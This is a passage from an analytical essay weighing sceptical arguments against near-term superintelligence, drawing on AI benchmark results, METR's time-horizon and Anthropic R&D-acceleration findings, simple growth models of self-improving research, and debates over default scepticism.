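### Hattiangadi's argument

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi has an argument that would cover every technique. She gave it in a video clip for the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, and her colleague there, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes it at length. It can be set out like this:

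1. The claim that AI will soon be smarter than us depends on machines learning to build machines smarter than themselves, and eventually smarter than us.
2. Nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to do that. Anyone who could would have built such a machine already.
3. If nobody can say what operations would produce a thing, the claim that it will soon exist is pure speculation.
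4. Pure speculation gives no rational basis for concern.
5. So there is no rational basis for concern that AI will become smarter than us.

She first attacks the claim that superintelligence is likely by 2030, but her conclusion has no date. Even if all the premises about "soon" were true, they would not show that there is nothing to worry about in 2045. The first premise is also too strong, since some people expect superintelligence from human research alone. And people often know how to build something years before it exists, because building takes time and money.

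Häggström rejects the inference that because nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI, there is no reason for concern. The inference isn't specific to AI, so it would apply to any technology that does not yet exist. If it were sound, economists would have no rational basis for forecasting growth, because they expect much of it to come from new technology. Einstein and Szilard would also have had no rational basis for warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in August 1939. Häggström adds that the conclusion could mean either that the probability is insignificant or that we should ignore it however large it is, and he thinks the argument fails either way.

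Hattiangadi could answer both examples. An economist who forecasts growth doesn't need any particular invention to arrive, only some inventions. By August 1939 physicists had split uranium with neutrons and knew roughly what a bomb would require. A better example for Häggström is the semiconductor industry, whose roadmaps used to show in red the targets that had no known manufacturing method. Engineers met many of those targets anyway, so a planner who ignored them would have planned badly.

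Premise 3 is also least convincing for AI, the technology she applies it to, because engineers who train a model do not specify the operations it will carry out. They choose a goal and a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model does better at it, and afterwards they can explain only a small part of what the model does. Nobody could have listed in advance the operations that today's models use to write working programs.

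The lack of a known method is still a reason to expect a longer wait, because with most technologies a method comes some years before the product. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence by 2030 is 20 percent likely, which is odds of 1 to 4. They then consider that nobody can state a method for building it, and judge this half as likely if superintelligence will arrive by 2030 as if it won't. The odds fall to 1 to 8, or about 11 percent. If they judged it a tenth as likely, the probability would fall to a little over 2 percent. The more often training finds methods that nobody wrote down, the better supported the smaller adjustment seems. We can check how often this happens, because sceptics have named particular abilities that they thought existing methods could not produce.

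### Obstacles that people named

Karnofsky (2025) writes in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that until about 2015 it was easy to name simple things that people could do and AI could not, such as recognising an object in a photograph or transcribing speech. By 2025 he found it hard to give any stable list. He acknowledges doubts about particular benchmarks, but thinks measurement problems alone are unlikely to explain the change, because practical uses of AI grew at the same time.

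In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, with several thousand arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. GPT-3 answered about a third correctly after simply being trained on them. By what the researchers called a naive extrapolation, reaching 80 percent this way would take a model with about 10¹⁶ parameters, or adjustable numbers, more than fifty thousand times GPT-3's 175 billion. They proposed a better method instead. In March 2023 OpenAI reported 92 percent for GPT-4, although it had included some of the practice problems in the training data. Much of the improvement in the field came from getting models to write out their working before they answered. A method really had been missing, and it was very simple. We can therefore infer little about how many years remain from the number of innovations still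 needed.

François Chollet, the critic of the intelligence explosion, published a set of visual puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system could work out an unfamiliar rule. Language models did badly on them for about five years. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player must discover. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that humans could solve every game, while the best AI model scored 0.37 percent, or 0.50 percent in a revision the next month. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 percent, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5*.

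On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the foundation published two results for it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Each result used a different harness, the software that surrounds a model and manages its memory and actions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare companies, and 99.9 percent with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the higher figure. Either score is a very large rise in six months, but only the lower one is comparable with the earlier scores. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

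The same happened in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recounts that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, people with proven records of accurate prediction gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. That month the research organisation Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of fifty research-level problems with computer-checkable answers. The best model at launch solved about 5 percent of them. Epoch later found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected Tier 4, which OpenAI rounds to 98. The two scores come from different sets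 of problems, but the corrections could hardly explain a rise from 5 to 98 percent.

### The length of a task

People have also doubted that models could keep working on anything long. In late 2025 Newport wrote that the best coding models seemed to struggle to consistently produce programs more advanced than basic demonstrations. METR measures something close to this. It pays skilled programmers to do a task, records how long they take, and gives the same task to AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

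P(success on a task of length t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs, β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI runs. The curve is an average. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

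Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the horizons as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Its margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

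METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 that added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Recent models such as Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information.

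Marcus objects that 50 percent is a low bar, and that the main problem with these systems has always been reliability. The formula gives a rough measure of how much this matters. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50 percent success and 4 hours at 80 percent, which fits a β of 1. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the model would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. This supports Marcus, since few employers would trust a worker that unreliable. But raising the 99 percent horizon to 16 hours would take between six and seven doublings, or about two years at the current rate. On these assumptions, poor reliability would delay progress but not stop it. The assumptions may fail, and METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, all of them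 very short. METR expects the 99 percent trend to be similar because the 50 and 80 percent trends are similar to each other.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes a more basic complaint about the earlier measurements, that the tasks were contrived and the human comparison group was small and biased. METR had itself listed ways in which its tasks differ from real work. A computer can score them all, they involve no other people or AI agents, and few penalize a mistake. These flaws could have made some of the numbers far off, but it is harder to see how they could have made successive models appear to progress from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take days.

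### The Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof the next day.

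Checking the statement matters as much as checking the proof, because a flawless proof of a slightly different claim would be worthless. The checkers confirmed that Alpöge had proved the version already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland at MIT found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Independent checking programs also accepted the proof. The proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis, but only for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check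 new results* calls the computer check as close to confirmation as anyone can offer for now.

The other result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The prize problem asks whether their solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved it with a model it has not released. Williams wrote on 22 November that a computer-checked proof "appears to have solved" the problem. He was less guarded about the Riemann proof, which he described as independently verified.

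Claude found the Riemann proof with Alpöge, who worked with it for about six weeks and steered it towards certain approaches, though he says that it "far outpaced" him near the end. According to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he also admits that he does not yet understand every argument in the proof. This counts against Hattiangadi's third premise, because a year earlier nobody could have specified the operations that would produce the proof, and Alpöge still can't explain all of them.

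### Work that a computer cannot mark

Mathematics in Lean is about as easy to check as any work can be. Developers can have a model attempt a problem thousands of times and reinforce whatever succeeds, a method called reinforcement learning. This method is much harder to use when success is vague or takes years to show, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research.

METR's November update included tasks of this kind, and models did poorly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

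Other researchers found similar weaknesses. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from unpublished machine-learning papers to agents, which are models that act by themselves over many steps. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. The study covered only two cases, and both models are older than Astra, but the work was closer to real research than most benchmarks are.

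METR also had six models attempt a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two made training about 1 and 1.5 percent faster. METR estimated, very roughly, that human contributors need $2,500 for each percent of speedup. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 percent of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but many of them were not very original.

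Figures from inside the companies fall between these failures and the benchmark scores. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents went from 23 to 46 percent success on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. These tasks are well beyond basic demonstrations, so Newport's remark about coding models no longer holds up well, though the word "consistently" still makes it partly defensible. According to a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's researchers also said that the main ideas behind its latest models still came mostly from humans. One researcher believed their own judgment of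 which ideas deserved attention was better than the AI's, but was not at all sure this would last.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He calculates that the 80 percent time horizon for real work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, even after he adjusts the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates from benchmarks are 41 times higher than the Google figure and 33 times higher than the OpenAI one. Part of the gap arises because METR's programmers were new to each task, and Naam notes that a specialist might have been up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four to be explained by the messiness of real work. But he also finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that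 continues, extrapolations from benchmarks will become less accurate each year.

A job is messier still, and METR says even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could do every job. METR compares AI with someone new to the work, mostly tests software tasks, and leaves out dealing with other people. Most jobs also involve knowing what someone wants. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user meant.

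### What follows when an obstacle falls

Suppose a sceptic doubts that superintelligence can be built because it requires some ability that no existing method can produce. If a model then shows that ability, the sceptic loses that reason for doubt. But superintelligence may still be far off, because it may require other abilities as well. Imagine ten obstacles, each with an 80 percent chance of being overcome by a certain date, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are overcome by then is about 11 percent. If one is overcome early, the chance rises only to about 13 percent.

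But the obstacles are probably not independent. More computing power and reinforcement learning helped with several of them at once, and Ruan and colleagues found that scores on different tests tend to rise together. So each time researchers overcome one obstacle, we should think it more likely that they will overcome the others. We should also put less trust in the next person who announces a barrier, particularly if their previous barriers lasted a year or two.

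Almost every barrier that AI has broken was a task that a computer could mark, partly because researchers like such tests and partly because models can practise on them. AI's success at these tasks is therefore weaker evidence about judgment than a simple count of broken barriers suggests. Someone who says that nobody knows how to build superintelligence would do best to base the claim on judgment, where METR's results support it, and to say what score on which test would change their mind.

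## The view that limits will keep progress gradual

A sceptic can accept that engineers will eventually overcome every obstacle and still expect this to take a very long time. On this view, AI keeps improving, but its progress depends on things that greater intelligence can't speed up much, such as experiments, factories, computing power and people's willingness to change how they work. Good's intelligence explosion would never start, and if superintelligence arrived at all, people would have decades of warning. If this view is right, superintelligence is less likely to be built by an early date, but the effect on the chance for later dates is less clear.

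### AI as a normal technology

The best-known statement of the view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control and whose effects will spread over decades, as those of electricity did. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

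Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adoption, in which people and organisations learn to use the products. New methods can appear every few months, but adoption is slow, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital has to find out whether a system is safe, and decide who answers for its errors, before doctors can rely on it. Even a plainly better technology can take decades to bring large benefits. Many early factory owners replaced their steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power round the building. They gained much more after rebuilding their factories around small motors on each machine, but that took a generation or more.

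This seems right about adoption in general, and it should make people wary of forecasts that most jobs will vanish in two years. But for an AI company to build better AI, only its own researchers have to adopt the technology, and they have done so quickly. Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code its engineers merge, a figure that Gautam Mukunda of the Yale School of Management cites in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. As for the methods, Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will have to learn much of what it needs from experience in real settings, where trials are slow and costly.

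### Factories and slow experiments

Mukunda cites the 80 percent figure but argues that it won't lead to the outcome people fear. His example is the Manhattan Project. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculates that Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bomb, accounted for 4 percent of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. Plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent, and cleverer physicists would still have needed them.

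He adds that intelligence helps most where results are quick and clearly right or wrong, as in coding and mathematics. A cancer treatment, however, has to be tested on living bodies, which take years to respond. A better researcher might choose better treatments to test but couldn't make patients respond sooner. Because people apply intelligence first where feedback is fast, the remaining problems are those where it helps least.

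But cost shares are an unreliable guide, because they measure money rather than delay. The plants would have been useless without the 4 percent spent on working out how to use their product. (Mukunda quotes Oppenheimer, who told Congress that the bomb needed both.) AI's equivalent of the Tennessee plants is data centres, which people are already building. By Mukunda's figures, four companies alone expect about $760 billion of capital spending this year. Most important, AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments on computers, so by his own criterion it is a field where AI should help a lot. His argument is much stronger against the claim that a superintelligence would quickly cure cancer, or take over the world, than against the claim that someone will build one.

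### Thorstad against the explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He describes the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses any human. Few quantities accelerate for long, so he thinks anyone who predicts such growth needs unusually good evidence.

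Thorstad then gives reasons to expect the opposite. Good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. A process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part. Physical resources run out. Enormous increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance. He also examines Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments for rapid growth, and concludes that neither provides the evidence the hypothesis needs.

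Whether gains in intelligence count as modest depends on the units, and intelligence has no natural unit. In chess, each doubling of a program's computing power has tended to add a roughly fixed number of rating points, so exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear growth in ratings. But a lead of 400 rating points means that the stronger player scores about ten points for every one the weaker player scores, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. Measured by these odds, the same progress was exponential. Thorstad could fairly reply that his opponents need a unit just as badly, because saying that intelligence "accelerates" is meaningless without one. One way around the difficulty is to measure an AI by how much research it can do.

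### A simple model of the feedback

As AI takes over AI research, two effects pull against each other. Better AI adds research effort, but every improvement that someone finds leaves the next one harder to find. Economists write this as

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is capability, R is research effort and c is a constant. λ determines how much extra effort helps. Doubling the effort doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41 percent if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. β determines how fast ideas get harder to find as A rises.

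While humans do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose AI does it, so that R rises in proportion to A. Then

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

and progress speeds up only if λ is greater than β. If λ − β is 0.2, one doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, so progress becomes about 15 percent faster. If λ − β is −0.2, the same doubling makes progress about 13 percent slower.

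These changes are small, but they compound. Suppose the first doubling of A takes a year. Ten doublings, which make A about a thousand times larger, then take just under six years if λ − β is 0.2 and about twenty years if it is −0.2. (In the faster case the formula has A reaching infinity before the eighth year, which only means that something the formula leaves out would have intervened.)

The usual evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. As The Korea Times relays, they found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This sounds like bad news for an intelligence explosion, but in the model it is nearly the reverse. Chip density doubled some twenty times over the period they studied, at a fairly steady pace. An 18-fold rise in effort was therefore enough to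 offset the added difficulty of twenty doublings:

18^λ = 2^(20β)

This makes β only about a fifth of λ. If research effort had risen in proportion to chip density, it would have grown a millionfold, and progress would have sped up enormously. Effort didn't rise that much, because denser chips do not turn into researchers. AI research may resemble chips, or it may resemble crop yields, where Bloom and his co-authors found that gains took far more research effort. Either way, the 18-fold increase in researchers doesn't show which of the two exponents is larger.

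Limits on computing power change the result. AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a company can copy its AI researchers much more easily than its computers. Suppose that thinking and experiment compute count equally, so that R is the square root of their product. With compute fixed, R rises only as the square root of A, and the exponent λ − β becomes λ/2 − β. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 0.2 with unlimited compute, so progress speeds up. With fixed compute it is −0.1, and each doubling of A slows progress by about 7 percent. If the company keeps buying computers, progress picks up again, but its pace then depends partly on how fast builders can put up data centres and power stations.

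The limit may also be stricter than a square root. Amdahl's law, which Mukunda mentions, applies when only part of a process can be sped up. If a fifth of the time needed to develop a new model goes on training runs that nobody can shorten, AI can make the whole process at most five times as fast, however capable it becomes.

Nobody has measured λ and β for AI research well enough to be sure which is larger. In a model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought, fully automated AI research has about a 60 percent chance of producing three years of progress in one. Mukunda points out that even they assume the returns fall as software approaches its limits.

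### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Until recently, people outside AI companies could only guess whether AI was speeding up AI research. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on access to the company's internal records.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their effort was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic refused a small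 number of requests for data, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast successive models' scores rose before and after October 2025, and included three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. In the main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's benchmark progress in the past year matched that "between October 2023 and October 2025".

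Drawing also on interviews and internal data, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes METR's text at length, also cites the figure in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's own report on the model's abilities and risks, published with the model in September. The estimates compare as follows.

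| Estimate | Times the earlier rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) | Mowshowitz |
| AECI since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Mowshowitz |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | Bot Mutiny |
| AECI, models from all developers included | 1.4 | Bot Mutiny |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 | Infobae |
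| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 | Mowshowitz |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the tasks was distributed. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

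METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October 2026. Taken literally, this means that without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR called the 80 percent figure very uncertain, and thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the figure, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

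### How far to trust the finding

Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about a hundred pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

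This problem affects the 80 percent share more than the twofold speed-up, because outsiders can partly test the speed-up against the public scores of released models. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement), the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried this expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced. Most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent share is redacted, so outsiders have to take it on trust. METR has no obvious motive to exaggerate, but it acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions.

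METR's staff started from something like the sceptics' view. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of their text, they thought a marked speed-up would be surprising because of diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power. Most of those on the project then changed their minds, which is one consideration in favour of their conclusion. They also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data and computing power that would stop progress within twelve months, and saw no good evidence of any. But they were not confident about this, because their picture of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

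The philosopher Toby Ord has offered the best objection so far to the reading of the test scores. He points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Rodriguez reports that, after allowing for the jump, progress since then is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part that Anthropic left in. This is probably true, but it can't persuade a reader who can't see the rest. Brinsa notes a better reply, which is that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump.

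Something other than AI doing research could still cause a lasting change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On three measures of capability, these models brought a one-off jump and improved two to three times as fast as other models. On a fourth, Epoch found no acceleration. Human researchers developed reasoning models, so at least one large speed-up in AI happened without much help from AI.

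### From a doubling to an explosion

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats METR's finding as a sign of a much larger rise in researchers' productivity. She works at METR but took no part in the project. An AI's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the quality of its algorithms. Growth in computing power did not accelerate, so for the overall pace to double, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computers for experiments grows no faster than before, labour must have risen by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Since the speed-up began, ideas have also become harder to find at a faster rate, so she guesses that AI now makes researchers about ten times as productive. If the process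 compounds, she says, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, saying that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, roughly double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But they voted with emoji on Slack, and METR gave the polls little weight. METR (2026) had already complained in May that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports was weak evidence, partly because it was so small. In the same review, METR warned that the company's argument overlooked the chance of a substantial speed-up well before AI could do the research alone.

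Cotra's calculation also gives sceptics some support. If researchers really are ten times as productive but their company is only twice as fast, then most of the extra productivity is being lost to limited computing power and harder problems, which are the limits Thorstad and Mukunda have in mind.

The twofold speed-up doesn't show that λ exceeds β, either. Suppose that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, so that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, and that AI suddenly becomes useful enough to quadruple research effort. The growth rate then jumps by a factor of 4^0.6, or about 2.3. After A and research effort both double from there, progress is still twice as fast as it was before AI helped. An evaluator measuring progress at that moment would find a twofold speed-up and might reasonably expect it to continue, although it would already be fading.

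Telling the two cases apart requires watching the pace over several doublings. After one doubling, a λ − β of 0.2 and one of −0.2 give growth rates that differ by about a third, well inside METR's range of uncertainty. After three doublings, the rates differ by more than a factor of two. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, but it mentions them only as a reason its estimate might be too low.

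Ramez Naam's finding that time horizons for real work at OpenAI grew slowly suggests the opposite, and it covers most of the time that METR spent at Anthropic. The companies may differ, but the measures also differ, since the AECI rewards tasks with checkable answers and Naam's figures come from messier work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers reported "signs of life". If humans still have to choose what to work on, Amdahl's law implies that this step will limit the overall speedup, just as training runs do.

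Anthropic itself now accepts that the pace of progress has changed. Its safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has made progress twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much. In August the company said in the public version of its Risk Report that it had not reached a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. In early November a filing for Anthropic's stock-market flotation said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, and a later filing said it had done so, according to Rodriguez. McCandlish has promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, which might let outsiders check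 more of METR's analysis.

### Delay and its limits

In the simple model, even steep diminishing returns never stop progress. If research effort stayed constant, A would still grow without limit, eventually in proportion to t^(1/β), where t is time. With β at 0.8, waiting ten times as long would yield about eighteen times the capability. To argue that superintelligence is too unlikely to matter, and not just that progress will be gradual, a sceptic needs either a ceiling below superintelligence that nobody can get round or a delay so long that no one alive need care. Thorstad's physical constraints might impose a ceiling, but no one has shown that it lies below superintelligence. A human brain runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb, so energy, at least, doesn't look like a barrier to human-level intelligence.

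Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on a ceiling either. They argue that adjustment will take decades, during which people will find faults and keep control. If they are right, great harm is less likely even if superintelligence eventually comes. That is a reason to be less frightened, but there is still plenty to do in the meantime. In the worked example, diminishing returns lengthened the time from six years to twenty. That difference matters a great deal to a government deciding what to do this year, but someone leaving school now would still be under forty when the twenty years were up.

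## The case for dismissing it without a detailed argument

Judging whether diminishing returns will slow AI down requires weighing two exponents that nobody has measured and a METR report from which Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. Few people will do this. Many of the rest still say that superintelligence is too unlikely to worry about, and there is a respectable case that they are entitled to, even if they can't name a flaw in the opposing arguments.

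### Default scepticism

The case starts from a low prior, which Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, calls "default scepticism" in a November 2026 essay. He is discussing three views he finds among people who work on AI: that AI systems will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. If all three are right, the change would be the largest and fastest in human history. Williams writes that crazy things rarely happen and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, so people should start out doubtful, before they look at any benchmarks.

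This is reasonable, but the low prior applies mostly to the prediction that superintelligence will transform the world. Someone could expect superintelligence in 2040 and agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that hospitals and factories will take decades to adjust to it. Its arrival would still be remarkable, but it might not be the fastest change in history, so the prior shouldn't be quite so low.

Williams doesn't think default scepticism settles the matter. He knows of no knockdown argument against the people he affectionately calls the "crazy AI people", so he thinks sceptics must accept that those people might be right. He thinks the best sceptical arguments dispute the speed and scale of what is coming but not its direction. He also says the believers have often forecast AI's abilities better than their critics. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecast "AI 2027", wrote a scenario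 of how AI would develop up to 2026, and Williams says it has held up surprisingly well. Still, Mounk reports in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us* that Williams finds the arguments for a rogue AI killing everyone not very persuasive, though he says we shouldn't be "completely dismissive" of them.

### Which past cases to count

How low the prior should be depends on which past cases we count. In his 2016 talk, Cegłowski counts prophecies. He imagines, in a passage reproduced by (Roughly) Daily, visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare for "the Great Upbeaming". You can take the inside view and examine their arguments on the merits, or take the outside view, noting the robes and remembering how such predictions usually turn out. Cegłowski recommends the outside view for superintelligence because its believers are often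 clever enough to out-argue anyone.

Prophecies of apocalypse have a terrible record, as MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* accepts, but that record is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction in the history books must have failed. Warnings of smaller catastrophes sometimes come true, as epidemiologists' warnings of a pandemic did in 2020. The record also bears mainly on P(great harm, if built by T) and is poor evidence about whether engineers can build a superintelligent machine.

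MIRI replies that some predictions that look absurd from the outside come true. People had tried and failed to fly for centuries, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason was wrong. If the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that his work would save a billion lives, a sceptic could have answered that almost nobody in history had done such a thing. I don't find this fully convincing, because MIRI picked both examples with hindsight. Thousands of people may have had plans as grand as Borlaug's that came to nothing, and someone who dismissed all such plans would have been right nearly every time. MIRI partly concedes this, accepting that we can miss every "first" when mistakes do little harm, but not when they do a lot. But the harm a mistake would do doesn't make the prediction any more probable.

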